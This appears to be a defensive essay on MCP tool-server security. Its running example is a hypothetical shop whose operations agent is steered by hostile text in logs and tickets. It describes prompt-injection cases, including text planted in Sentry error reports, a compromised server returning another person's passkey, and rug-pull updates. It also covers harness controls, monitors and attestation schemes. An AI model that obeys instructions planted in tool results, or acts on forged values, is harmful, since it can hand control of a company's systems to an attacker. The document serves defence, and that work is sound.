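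These percentages follow from the assumptions and are weak evidence about real engineers. The argument about repetition is sound, though, and suggests an easy remedy. When the harness refused all requests after the first one in a task, the share of attacks that led to a severe action fell from 100% to 17%. The shop should probably stop accepting requests from an agent that asks for a third different DNS change in one night.

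Tallam and Miller suggest that an agent should read open data without confirmation, ask for light confirmation before changes within the user's own environment, and require several forms of authentication for irreversible or outside actions. Taint marks can also reduce the number of requests, but relying on them is risky. In the simulation, the researchers used a weaker monitor and raised the threshold for mandatory approval so that most requests depended on the taint mark. When the taint tracking then failed, severe actions rose from 1.7% to 7.7%. At the shop, a wrong "trusted" label on the log server would likewise stop the agent from asking the engineer for approval, so DNS changes to new addresses should need approval whatever the label.

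A second model could act as the approver at night so that no engineer has to be woken, but if it reads the same log records, the same text may deceive it. It would be safer if the second model saw only the engineer's request and the proposed call, as Shaw's reviewing model does.

### Reducing results to typed fields

Free text gives an attacker room to explain, persuade and instruct. The harness can remove that room by converting each result into a few fields of a fixed type before the planning model sees it. In FIDES, the planning model asks a question about a hidden variable and specifies the form of the answer. The separate model reads the text, and the harness forces its output into that form. Costa and colleagues order the forms by how much they can carry:

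yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A policy may accept a yes/no answer drawn from untrusted text, because the text's author controls only one bit. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits.

The shop could have the separate model classify each error as a full disk, an expired certificate, a failed machine, a faulty release or something else. With five options, the attacker controls about 2.3 bits per error. The attacker can still cause a false report of a failed machine, and so trigger whatever repair the harness allows for that fault, but can't supply a command or an address.

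The agent also loses information. An unusual fault is classified as "something else" and waits for an engineer, and the detail that explains a fault is often in the wording of the error message. The planning model may ask more questions to compensate, but twenty yes/no answers can carry up to twenty bits, so the harness should also limit the number of questions. There is little evidence of how well this works in practice. Costa and colleagues left the forced formats out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them.

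Some fields are dangerous even when they are too short to hold an instruction. An IPv4 address has only 32 bits, but a malicious one can send all of the shop's customers to an attacker's machine.

### False values in the correct format

An attacker who has compromised a server doesn't need to plant any instructions. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, demonstrated this with a server that manages access to doors. The agents in their study write a short program that calls several MCP tools, instead of calling them one at a time. One of the server's tools returns a person's passkey, and the researchers changed it to return someone else's:

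1. The user asks which doors Emma can open.
2. The agent requests Emma's passkey, and the server returns John's.
3. The agent puts the key into a database query.
4. The query runs normally and returns the doors that John can open.

The results were similar with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A more capable model would have no obvious advantage, because nothing in a passkey shows whose it is. The reply contained no hostile text for a filter to find, a typed field would have accepted the passkey, and the query was what the user had asked for. Taint tracking could have marked the passkey as untrusted, but most policies would still allow an untrusted value in a read-only query.

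Felendler and colleagues list this attack as affecting only agents that write programs. That seems too narrow, since an ordinary agent that copied the key into its next call would get the same wrong answer. They report that their defences, which include a second model that compares results with the request, blocked all their attacks in every trial. However, they did not test attackers who knew about the defences, and the second model would probably need its own record of who holds which key to recognise a wrong passkey.

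Even an honest server can return a well-formed value that an outsider chose. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, labelled as trusted, and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. Costa and colleagues point out that this broke no policy. But an outsider who can make a payment appear in the account also chooses its amount.

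To guard against false values, the company needs some way to test the value itself or to limit its effect.

**A second source.** Before using an address from the log, the harness could look it up in the company's list of machines. Nikolaou and colleagues show how to make such a step compulsory. One of their rules, for an agent that isolates infected computers ("hosts") from a network, is

AG(host_from_qllm ⇒ A[¬call_isolate_host U call_confirm_host]).

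If the name of a host came from the model that reads untrusted text, the agent may not isolate that host until it has called a tool that confirms the host. A program checks the plan against this rule before any tool runs and returns a plan that fails to the planning model for correction. The rule guarantees only that the confirmation takes place. If the list of machines copies its data from the same compromised server, the agent will check a false address against a false record and confirm it.

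The system that creates a record could sign it before handing it to the server, so that the harness could detect any change the server made. The signature has to cover the right data. In the passkey experiment, a signature on the key alone would have passed, because John's key was genuine, so the signature would have to cover the name and the key together. A compromised server could still withhold records or return an old one, so the signing system would also need to sign a date and a sequence number. Signatures would not help detect the false browser header, because the shop's own application wrote that record and would have signed it.

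**A limit on what one value may trigger.** Let A be the set of actions that the harness allows on the strength of a single value. The worst that a false value can do is then

max h(a), taken over every a in A,

where h(a) is the harm from action a. At the shop, a log record alone might let the agent restart a machine or move traffic to a standby that engineers had registered in advance. An attacker who forged the record could interrupt sales for a while but couldn't take over the domain. For a new address, the harness would require a match in the list of machines and an engineer's approval. Some genuine faults would therefore last until the engineer woke up, and the company has to weigh those lost sales against the chance of losing the domain.

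This limit works only if the DNS tool makes the change the harness requests. The harness can check this too, by looking up the shop's domain from outside the company after each change and comparing the result with its request.

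## What the server's owner can secure and check

The shop's support team owns the ticket server and can usually look up who wrote a piece of text, because the database records which account filed each ticket. The harness often has to infer this. The support team also decides who may file tickets, what code the server runs and which fields it returns.

The table follows text on its way through a server and gives the effect of each measure in the three conditions.

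| Measure | Relaying server | Misconfigured server | Compromised server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control who can write | Fewer outsiders can plant text | Closes faults that let strangers write | No effect |
| Authenticate callers and limit network reach | No effect on text that arrives by the normal route | The main remedy | Makes a takeover harder, but does not help afterwards |
| Narrow the server's back-end rights | No effect | Limits what a faulty query can change | Protects stored records if the server has no password that can change them |
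| Return less text | Leaves less room for instructions | Helps if the fault is elsewhere | No effect |
| Mark what outsiders wrote | Shows the harness which parts to distrust | Fails if strangers can write under employees' names | The attacker chooses the marks |
| Log results | Shows which record contained the text | Can show who changed a record | Helps only if the log is on another machine |

### Writers, callers and back-end rights

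The platform team could stop the shop's applications copying browser headers into the error log, or allow it only while someone is investigating a browser problem. The support team has to accept tickets from customers, but it can require an account before anyone files one. Zhang and colleagues rate an attacker's control over a source as high if anyone can write to it, medium if writing requires an account or a role, and low if it requires local access. Requiring an account would move tickets from high to medium. An attacker can still open an account, but the shop can then block it and find everything else the attacker wrote from it.

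The server also has to check who is calling its tools. A caller usually proves its permission with a token, a string that an authorisation server issues. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a server must reject any token issued for a different service. Otherwise an attacker who steals an employee's token for the room-booking system could use it to edit tickets. If a server keeps data between calls, such as a half-finished form, it gives the caller an identifier for that data, which another caller might guess. The guidance suggests storing the data under both the identifier and the user's identity, taken from the verified token.

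A server that serves a single machine can communicate with its client through standard input and output, which other machines cannot reach. A shared server needs HTTP, so its owner should restrict which parts of the network can connect to it. If a tool fetches web pages, its outgoing requests need limits too. For clients that fetch addresses during login, the guidance recommends blocking internal addresses, checking the target of every redirect and sending requests through a proxy that enforces the company's rules. The same controls would suit a tool that fetches pages. The guidance also warns developers not to write their own address checks, because attackers can disguise an internal address by writing it in octal or hexadecimal.

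A search tool needs a read-only database account, which limits the harm from an SQL injection flaw like the one in the Doris server. The tool that edits tickets needs an account with more rights. If both tools run in one server, an attacker who takes over that server gets the passwords to both accounts, so the support team should run them as separate servers.

### How MCP's authorisation rules changed

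How well a server checks its callers depends partly on when its developers wrote it. MCP's designers first had in mind one application talking to a process on the same machine, as Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, recounts, and the first version, of November 2024, had no authorisation framework. Later revisions added one in stages:

- **March 2025.** Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced a framework based on OAuth 2.1.
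- **June 2025.** Tool servers no longer had to log users in or issue tokens. Parecki (2025), who worked on the change, explains that a separate authorisation server took over both jobs. Model Context Protocol (2025) also required clients to name the server for which they want a token, so that a hostile server can't obtain one that works elsewhere.
- **November 2025.** Model Context Protocol (2025) added another way for clients to find the right authorisation server, and a way for servers to request further permissions only when a caller needs them.
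- **July 2026.** Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another. When a login reply names its issuer, they must also check that name against the one they recorded.

The issuer check protects a client that uses several authorisation servers, one of which an attacker controls. Without it, the attacker may get the client to send them a login code that an honest server issued. The check does nothing if the honest server leaves its name out of the reply, and the July revision only recommends including it.

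Authorisation is still optional in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), so a server can comply with the newest revision and still accept calls from anyone. Many servers will also stay on older revisions for some time. The release notes in *MCP* say that software development kits will adopt the July revision at their own pace and that the previous revision may remain in use indefinitely. The July revision removes the opening handshake and the sessions that earlier servers used, so some owners will have to rewrite code to upgrade. Even Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published on the day of the release, describes support as still rolling out.

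The revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, which lets a client sign itself up with an authorisation server automatically. Features deprecated under the new policy stay in the specification for at least twelve months, so owners have little immediate reason to replace this one.

WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that clients and servers still widely omit two requirements of the June 2025 rules, though it gives no figures. The client must name the intended server when it requests a token, and the server must check that name when the token arrives. An owner can test the server's check by sending it a valid token issued for another service and seeing whether the server rejects it.

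### Returning less text

Authorisation doesn't restrict a customer who files a ticket in the normal way, so the owner can limit the effect of that customer's words only by changing what the server returns. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a server return no free text when the task needs only an identifier, a count or a status.

Their results support this, though they cover few cases. Six tools had effective sanitisation, which includes deliberately returning less information, and the evaluators judged the predicted attack implausible for all six. Other tools that blocked the predicted attack mostly did so by accident, so a developer who later adds a useful field to the reply could remove the protection without noticing.

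The platform team could split the shop's error search into three tools. The first would count errors by service. The second would list each failure's time, service and fixed error code. The third would return one complete record. The agent could begin most investigations with the first two, and would see a visitor's words only after calling the third. The harness could apply stricter rules from that call on. Shortening the returned text would help less, because an instruction can be very short.

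A ticket server can't go nearly as far, because the support team needs the customer's own words. Its owner can instead leave the text intact and mark who wrote it.

### Marking what outsiders wrote

When a server must return outside text, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a record of where the text came from and separating it structurally from text the server generates. The shop's ticket server could return the time and account in two fields and the customer's words in a third. In Tenet's Sentry attack, the planted text looked like part of Sentry's own template. Separate fields would let a program tell planted text from the template, however closely the attacker copied it.

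MCP has no standard mark for this purpose, and the July 2026 revision did not add one. In March, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features. The most relevant is SEP-1913, a draft by GitHub and OpenAI based on problems they had while running MCP in production. According to a summary on the page of a related proposal, *SEP-1862*, the draft would let servers attach an attribution to a result, along with hints that the data is sensitive, comes from outside or may be malicious. Servers could also mark each item separately in a mixed result, such as a list of search results. One record containing a visitor's header would then no longer lower the trust level of the other 199.

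In the meantime, an owner can mark data with its own field names, but the marks help only if the harness uses them. A harness like the one in FIDES could label the customer's words untrusted and the account name trusted. If the harness instead pastes the whole reply into the model's context, the marks are just more text that the model may ignore. The support team could therefore mark every ticket correctly without protecting anyone until the team that built the agent changed the harness.

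The two teams also need to agree on how the harness treats unmarked text. It should assume an outsider wrote it, so that if a developer forgets to mark a new field, the agent becomes less useful but not less safe.

### Logging what the server returned

After an attack, investigators need to know which record misled the agent and how it got into the database. For each call, the server should log the caller, the arguments, the identifiers of the records it used, the text it returned and the version of its own code. The July revision also documents how to send a tracing identifier with each request, which lets investigators match a call in the harness's log to the database query it caused.

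If the harness's log shows that the agent received a false address from the ticket server, the owner can check whether the address is also in the database. If it is, someone wrote it there, and the author field and the database's own log may show who. If it isn't, the server's code probably inserted it, which suggests that the server is compromised. This test isn't conclusive, because an attacker who can edit the database could restore the original row afterwards.

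A hash chain makes it harder to alter the log itself. Each new hash covers the latest entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If an attacker changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. But an attacker who controls the whole log can recompute them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a machine that the server can't reach.

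The log will also contain any hostile text that the server returned, so an agent helping with the investigation should treat the log as untrusted input.

### Pinned versions and signed tool definitions

A server's code can change after it passes a security review. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "rug pull", in which a developer publishes a useful server, waits until people depend on it and then issues an update that steals their credentials. The paper points out that MCP implementations have no mandatory version signing, change auditing or verification of an update's source.

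Owners can partly protect themselves by pinning, which means fixing the exact version of the server and of every package it uses, and storing a hash of each. If an attacker replaces a package, its hash no longer matches and the installation stops. Pinning doesn't help if the approved version was already malicious. It also delays security fixes, so someone has to review updates promptly.

A company can pin the tool definitions of a server that another company hosts, but not the server's code. Wang and colleagues describe ETDI, a proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler in which tool definitions are signed and a version change triggers a new approval check. The July 2026 revision of MCP should make it easier to compare definitions over time, although its stated reason is caching. A server's tool list no longer varies between connections and should be in a consistent order, so an unchanged list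 should produce the same hash.

Neither a hash nor a signature on the definitions reveals a change in the code behind them.

### Attested tool servers

In May 2026 Alfredo Metere of Enclawed, a company that makes security software for agents, proposed a check that a harness makes before it uses a server at all. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* sets it out in detail. For the shop's ticket server, it would work as follows:

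1. The support team writes a short document giving the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance, which is the most sensitive level of data it may handle. The document can also list the web addresses where it is valid.
2. The team signs the document with a private key that it keeps off the server, and the server publishes the result at a fixed address.
3. Before the agent uses any tool, the harness fetches the document and confirms that it describes an MCP server and has a signature.
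4. The harness looks up the signing key in its own list of trusted keys. It checks that the key has not expired and that its holder may approve servers at this clearance.
5. The harness verifies the signature. It then checks that rank(s) ≥ rank(r), where s is the server's clearance and r is the level the task requires. In the default scheme, public data ranks 0, internal data 1 and confidential data 2.
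6. If the document lists web addresses, the harness checks that the server's own address is among them.
7. If any check fails, the harness refuses the connection in strict mode. In permissive mode it reports the failure and leaves the decision to the operator.
8. For each call, the harness repeats the clearance check and looks for the tool on a list that the shop keeps for this server. It refuses any tool that isn't listed, even if the server advertises it.
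9. The harness records its decisions in a hash-chained log.

If every check passes, the shop has good evidence that the holder of a trusted key approved this server (at this address, if the document lists any) for data of this sensitivity. The agent is also limited to the tools the shop has listed. Together, these controls would stop a hostile server from joining under a familiar name and planted text from steering the agent to a deletion tool nobody meant it to have.

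As Metere says, the check does not prove that what the server returns is true. It also would not detect a compromised server, because an attacker who takes over the ticket server can leave the signed document in place. The document includes a version number but no hash of the code and no tool descriptions, so nothing connects that number to the program that is running. Metere proposes separate monitoring for tools that change after admission. He leaves document expiry dates and a quick way to revoke compromised keys for future work.

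Llama 3.2, a small language model, generated 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the software rejected all of them. These results mainly show that the software does what its design implies, since a list that accepts only exact names will reject any other name, and a model without the private key can't produce a valid signature. The handwritten tests were more useful because they revealed that an earlier version failed to check the server's address.

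No public server publishes such a document yet. Metere's software connected to Google's Gmail server using a manifest that his own company had signed. Providing one would be easier for internal servers, because one company controls both the server and the harness and can choose the format. A common standard may take longer. The charter of the Model Context Protocol's security group includes server attestation and changes after approval in the group's scope but sets no rules for either.

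### How well automated checks find faults

Before approving a server, its owner can scan it for faults. Two numbers describe a scanner's accuracy. Recall is the share of real faults that it finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct:

recall = TP / (TP + FN),  precision = TP / (TP + FP),

where TP counts correct warnings, FN missed faults and FP false alarms.

MCPSEC, the program by Zhang and colleagues that reads only tool names, descriptions and input schemas, has very high recall. Its precision is unknown because some of the 82 flagged tools that evaluators did not confirm as vulnerable may still be vulnerable. The researchers could not test some of these tools ethically and lacked access to others. Assuming that every unconfirmed tool is harmless, the published counts give a minimum precision.

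| | MCPSEC | Simpler language-model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools flagged, of 177 | 143 | 98 |
| Confirmed vulnerable tools found, of 95 | 94 | 81 |
| Recall | 98.9% | 85.3% |
| Flagged but unconfirmed | 49 | 17 |
| Minimum precision | 65.7% | 82.7% |

MCPSEC's recall is less impressive than it looks because it flagged four-fifths of all the tools. Flagging every tool would give 100% recall and at least 54% precision. MCPSEC's explanations are also less reliable than its warnings. Evaluators who read the source code found the predicted attack fully plausible for 105 of the 143 flagged tools (73%).

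For a ticket server, MCPSEC is still a better choice than the simpler reviewer, which did worst on collaboration services, and those return the same kind of text as a ticket server. MCPSEC cost an average of $1.65 per server with GPT-5.4, so an owner could run it on every server and have a person check the warnings. It looks only for outside text that a correctly working server relays, and it assumes the tool descriptions are truthful.

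An owner with access to the source code can also look for unsafe queries and commands. Hou and colleagues' program does this, but it produced 549 groups of candidate findings for 118 confirmed paths, so an owner should expect to review many false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* describes a similar scanner and tests it on 130 servers with known faults, but the scanner itself had discovered the faults in 67 of them. Recall measured on that set would overstate the scanner's ability to find faults, because faults that it can't detect are less likely to be in the set.

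*MCPGuard: Automatically Detecting Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers* is a survey, despite its title, and reports no test sample, precision or recall. It recommends AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from Tencent, where several of the survey's authors work. It also describes MCP-Guard, a separate system by other researchers that checks text first against fixed patterns, then with a trained classifier and finally with a language model. Because the names MCPGuard and MCP-Guard are so similar, an owner comparing products could easily attribute one project's results to the other.

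A scan before approval can't find code that an attacker installs afterwards. To catch that, the owner has to keep comparing hashes of the code on the server with hashes of the approved code. The comparison has to run from another machine, because an attacker who controls the server could falsify the result.

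## Who is responsible

Suppose a customer's ticket leads the shop's agent to point the shop's domain at an attacker's machine. The support team ran a ticket server that worked as designed. The security vendor's filter didn't scan the ticket because the shop had exempted that server. The team that built the agent relied on the support team's server and the vendor's filter. All three can defend what they did, even though the attacker still controls the shop's traffic.

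The support and platform teams are server owners. The team that built the agent is the deployer, since it connected the agent to those servers and granted its permissions. The filter vendor, the harness maker and the model developer are defence designers. An organisation can have two of these roles. Sentry, for example, runs a tool server and offers an agent, Seer.

### Duties in the MCP specification and security policy

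The MCP specification gives server owners a stricter duty than client developers. Servers "must" sanitise tool outputs, while clients "should" validate results before passing them to the model. In technical standards, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason.

Giving the stronger duty to the people who run the server is hard to justify for support tickets, because a server can't sanitise them thoroughly without making them useless to the support team. The people who build and configure the harness would then have the weaker duty, even though they know what else the agent can do with the text.

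The MCP project's security policy is narrower and covers only the faults its maintainers will treat as vulnerabilities. According to Model Context Protocol, these are flaws in the specification or the official software kits, such as ways around authentication, injection bugs and leaked tokens. The kits don't protect a client and a server from each other when both run on one machine and communicate through standard input and output (stdio), because a malicious server in that position can already run any code. If a deployer gives such a server fewer privileges than the client, the deployer must enforce that limit separately.

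This is sensible for a malicious program, but it doesn't settle who should deal with a trustworthy server that returns text written by an outsider. That case involves neither a flaw in the software kit nor an attack by the server.

### What the NSA asks of adopters

The US National Security Agency (NSA) puts most of the work of securing MCP on the organisations that adopt it. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, describes the protocol as flexible and underspecified, and says its security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The guidance quotes MCP's own documentation, which acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

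On tool results the NSA is unusually direct. Organisations should never implicitly trust an output, even from "previously vetted components", and should treat each one as untrusted input to the next step. By that standard, the shop should never have exempted its own servers from the filter. The NSA also advises organisations to:

- keep an inventory of their agents and tools, with versions and known faults;
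- scan their own networks for servers that lack a login or that nobody approved;
- log every call with its exact parameters and, where feasible, a hash of the result;
- block a value from passing into another tool when its source is ambiguous.

Some of these recommendations are for developers of clients or servers, but the NSA thinks deployers can implement most of them with ordinary software such as proxies and sandboxes, so they needn't wait for a vendor. It also warns that security proxies built for MCP are still immature. The guidance predates the July 2026 revision of MCP, so some of its criticisms of session handling are out of date.

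However, the guidance addresses the organisation as a whole, so it doesn't determine whether the shop's support team, the platform team or the agent's builders should keep the inventory.

### Anthropic's four layers

In a March letter to the US standards institute NIST, Anthropic (2026) divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools, the harness and the environment the agent runs in. It argues that the harness and the environment determine what an agent can do when something goes wrong. A model that obeys planted text does far less harm inside a tight sandbox than it does with broad access to files and passwords.

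Anthropic says model developers should make models more resistant to attack. It says deployers should isolate the agent, narrow its permissions, monitor it, validate its inputs and outputs, and keep logs, with more effort for agents that have more access. In its letter, Anthropic also recognises that a compromised tool can inject prompts as well as run code, and that the risk is greatest when another company hosts the tool.

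The letter is less specific about the people who run tools. Anthropic describes vetting by trusted parties as the main defence today and keeps a reviewed directory of tool connections. Anthropic also asks NIST to define "secure by default" for tool developers, which suggests that the industry has no agreed standard for server owners.

This division suits a company that sells models, because it places much of the responsibility on other layers. But Anthropic also makes harnesses such as Claude Code, so it bears part of that responsibility too. The argument is also consistent with the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, in which a strict check on tool calls blocked most attacks even though the models were easy to deceive.

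Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), written for a wider audience a month later, concludes that security depends on "choices made by every party involved". This is true but doesn't help the shop much, because each team there could reasonably assume that another had made the important choice.

### Placing each defence

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, tried to assign duties more precisely. They compared six earlier studies of MCP security and found that none of them assigned responsibility for enforcing a defence. Their own classification covers 49 attacks and six layers: the model provider, the host application, the client software, the server, the network and the supply chain. (The host and client layers together correspond roughly to the harness.)

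For each attack, they name a primary layer, the earliest point at which someone has enough authority and information to prevent it, and a secondary layer, which limits the damage if the primary one fails. In their worked example, a rug pull by a trusted tool, the registry that lists the tool has the primary duty, but it can check only the tool's description and declared interface. Because the malicious behaviour appears when the tool runs, only the host can contain it.

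The method is harder to apply to a hostile log record, because such a record fits several entries:

| Entry | What it covers | Layer with the primary duty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hostile text from a user, a tool's output or an outside resource | Model provider |
| Function return injection | Instructions inside a tool's result | Server |
| File-based injection | Hostile content in a file that a client or agent processes | Host application |
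| Resource type confusion or impersonation | Hostile content that looks like a harmless log or document | Client software |

The shop's platform team could cite the first row and the model's developer could cite the second. Both would be describing the same record.

Giving the server the primary duty for hostile results also makes sense only while its owner controls the server. Rostamzadeh and colleagues want their scheme to cover attackers who control servers, but an attacker who has taken over the ticket server won't sanitise its output. By their definition, the primary duty should then move to the first layer the attacker doesn't control, which is usually the harness.

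They also rated 13 existing products by which attacks each could plausibly address. No product covered more than 44% of the attacks assigned to the model provider, 38% of those assigned to the host, or 50% of those assigned to the server. The ratings are based on what the products are designed to do, not on tests, so real coverage could be lower. A company that wants one vendor to cover a whole layer will probably struggle to find a suitable product.

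### Sentry and Tenet Security

Tenet Security told Sentry on June 3, 2026 that anyone could steer coding agents by planting text in its error reports. Forkast reports that, according to Tenet, Sentry's leadership acknowledged the findings the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". By June 12, Sentry was filtering out one string used in the attack.

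Daniel Vaughan (2026) gives a narrower version of the reply in a blog post on the attack. He writes that Sentry's engineers were referring to the point where reports enter the system, and that they left the root cause to model vendors and agent developers. Vaughan considers this honest because Sentry designed that entry point to accept arbitrary input. Both accounts of Sentry's position are secondhand.

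Tenet blames agents for treating whatever an MCP server returns as authoritative. This partly supports Sentry's position, since Sentry also locates the underlying weakness in the agent. The two companies disagree about how much Sentry should do about it.

Sentry has a strong case that it can't reliably screen incoming reports. The credential for submitting them is public by design, and a genuine report may contain a command, a link or anything else a visitor typed. Sentry would have to judge which reports were genuine, and it can't see enough of the customer's application to do that. An attacker can also get past a filter for a particular string by changing it.

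But Sentry also controls how its MCP server returns those reports, and it could do more there. It knows which fields a stranger can fill in, while a customer may have to work this out from examples. Like the owner of any server that relays text, it could mark those fields or return less of them. This would reduce the problem, but a convincing false diagnosis might still mislead the model.

The August attack, in which Seer endorsed the attacker's fix, further weakens Sentry's position. If agent developers are responsible for handling hostile text, Sentry is responsible for how Seer handles it.

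Developers of agents and harnesses still have most of the work to do. Tenet carried out similar attacks successfully through Cloudflare and Datadog, and Forkast cites a VentureBeat report that PagerDuty and Jira have the same pattern. Better output from Sentry would protect only Sentry's customers, while a harness that handled outside text safely would protect its users whichever service the text came from.

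### OX Security and Anthropic

In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed over whether the maker of a shared component should protect everyone who builds on it. Their dispute was about command execution, but prompt injection raises the same question.

A client starts a local MCP server by running a command. OX, which sells tools for finding faults in code, examined GPT Researcher, a program that let its users supply this command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reports that any command entered there ran on the machine, even if no MCP server started. OX traced the behaviour to Anthropic's official MCP software kits.

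OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argues that Anthropic should have changed the kits. OX suggested that the kits run only commands on an approved list, or only those declared in a manifest. It expected one such change to protect every project built on the kits. Without it, OX's team had needed more than 30 disclosures to get individual projects repaired. OX also told ITPro that "Developers are not security engineers", and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to find the flaw.

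Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected. In the statement OX passed on, it said this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the file that holds the command. LangChain, whose software connects GPT Researcher to MCP, also called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with such connections and to make developers responsible for securing their code.

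OX's list of affected products contains evidence against both sides. Anthropic assumes in its reply that a user approves the change, but OX reports that attackers could exploit the coding tool Windsurf without any action by the user. In several other products, a stranger could enter the command through a web page without logging in. Anthropic had also warned NIST in March that people get used to clicking through approval prompts.

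However, Upsonic, another product on the list, already had a list of approved commands. Attackers could bypass it by giving harmful arguments to npx or npm, approved programs that can download and run other software. An approved list in the official kits might have the same weakness, and developers would have to install the new version to get it, so OX was too confident that one change would "instantly" protect everyone.

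OX's figure of more than 150 million downloads doesn't measure the number of vulnerable systems, since one developer may download a kit many times and most applications may never let a stranger choose the command.

The decision was also less clearly Anthropic's alone than OX suggests, because Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in late 2025. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published the same month as OX's report, Anthropic defended open protocols because they let people design security in "once, rather than patched together one deployment at a time". That is close to OX's argument. Anthropic was right that an application shouldn't run a stranger's command, but a safer default in the kits would still have helped developers who overlooked the danger.

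### What only the server's owner knows

The main argument for holding owners responsible is that they know things the agent's builders can't learn from tool results, such as who may edit a ticket and whether its author field is reliable.

Owners might add that an operations agent that disbelieved every log record could never find a fault. An agent can follow the NSA's advice to treat every output as untrusted and still use a log record for decisions that need little evidence, such as which machine to inspect. A DNS change needs stronger evidence, which usually comes from another server, so somebody still has to keep that server accurate.

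A team that built a ticket system for human readers can fairly object that it never agreed to supply data to an agent. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that someone later reuses for sensitive data. Whoever introduces such a new use should check whether the server suits it. But a team that offers its own MCP server has chosen to supply data to agents, so it should tell deployers which fields outsiders can write to.

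This duty matters more when the owner sells the server to others. Sentry's customers can't change its code, so they depend on what Sentry documents and how it formats its results. Any improvement Sentry makes also reaches all of them. The shop's support team serves only the team that built the agent, and the two can agree on a format in an afternoon. A manager can settle any disagreement between them, whereas Sentry's customers can only ask for a change or stop using the product.

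### Foreseeable failures and shared fixes

A defence designer can't reasonably claim to be surprised when an approved server returns a bad result. By mid-2026, Anthropic and the NSA had both publicly warned about this, and Tenet had demonstrated it. A vendor that sells protection for agents should expect its customers to have ticket systems and some of those systems to hold hostile text.

Designers can also protect many companies at once. Suppose each affected deployment faces one attack. Let u be the share of deployments that install a fix from the designer, and f the share of attacks that the fix stops. The share of attacks that still succeed is then

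1 − uf.

If deployers make their own repairs instead, with p the share that do so and g the share of attacks their repairs stop, the share of attacks that succeed is 1 − pg. The designer's fix is better whenever uf > pg. For example, a designer's fix that stopped 70% of attacks and reached 80% of deployments would leave 44% of attacks successful. A repair that stopped 95% of attacks, but that only 20% of deployers carried out, would leave 81% successful. So OX's argument holds even if an approved list is imperfect, provided the list stops enough attacks and enough developers install it.

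A designer's mistakes are multiplied in the same way. A filter that wrongly stops harmless work does so for every customer, and some will switch it off, which lowers u. Designers also lack local knowledge. A model developer can't know which addresses belong to the shop, and Anthropic points out that whether an action is consequential often depends on circumstances the model can't see.

Designers are best placed to set the defaults. A harness can treat every tool result as untrusted unless someone gives a reason to trust it, and a filter can check internal results unless the customer turns that check off. Microsoft's setup question about "external" tools, for example, would be safer if it asked whether anyone outside the company can write text that the tools return. Customers who then exempted a tool would at least be doing so deliberately.

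### The permissions the deployer chose

The platform team doesn't control the DNS tool, and a customer's ticket can't change a DNS record on its own. The agent's builders created the danger by giving one agent access to both the tickets and the DNS tool. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) treats "trust boundary and privilege design failures" as a separate category of threat from supply-chain failures. That category fits the shop's case, in which every component worked.

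The deployer is also the only party that can see this combination in advance. Anthropic says that deployers often test how well a model resists injection without examining the harness and environment, which determine the damage if the model fails. The shop's builders could have asked what the agent would be able to do if it followed malicious instructions in a ticket, and the answer would have been the same for any model and any filter that sometimes fails.

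In the deployer's defence, it may not have had the information to choose well. Anthropic concedes there is no agreed way to measure how secure an agent is, so buyers can't easily compare vendors' protections. The NSA also notes that a trusted server's capabilities or access to data can often change without a new approval.

Suppose only employees could file tickets when the builders connected the agent, and the support team opened the system to customers a year later. The original decision would have been more reasonable, but the later change would have made it wrong, much as happened with the permissions of Hardy's compiler. The support team should announce such a change, and the builders should then reconsider the agent's permissions.

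Lack of information is a weaker excuse for granting the DNS permission. Even without knowing anything about tickets, filters or models, the builders could have seen that an agent able to point the company's domain at any address could do great harm by mistake.

It would be unfair to blame the on-call engineer who asked for the repair, because the engineer had no reason to suspect the log and the builders had removed the approval step. Even if they restored it, the engineer wouldn't be mainly responsible. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupted it more. A deployer should expect users to let an agent act without approval more often as they gain experience, and should design the approval request so that a tired person can check it.

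### When "out of scope" is a fair limit

HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a server that connects agents to a store of passwords and keys. It excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model, which seems fair because HashiCorp can't retrain its customers' models. It also warns customers about threats from other servers, so readers can see which problems remain.

The MCP project makes a similar exclusion for its reference servers. Its *Security Policy* describes them as educational examples that are not ready for production, and the project doesn't accept vulnerability reports for them. A maintainer who publishes an example has less responsibility than a company that sells a service. But the exclusion works only if people read it. A developer in a hurry can copy an example into a working system, and colleagues who later connect an agent to it may never see the notice.

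An exclusion is fair if people can find it before relying on the product, and if someone else can realistically cover what it leaves out. The MCP project's rule on local servers meets both conditions, because the policy states it openly and a deployer can isolate the server with an ordinary sandbox.

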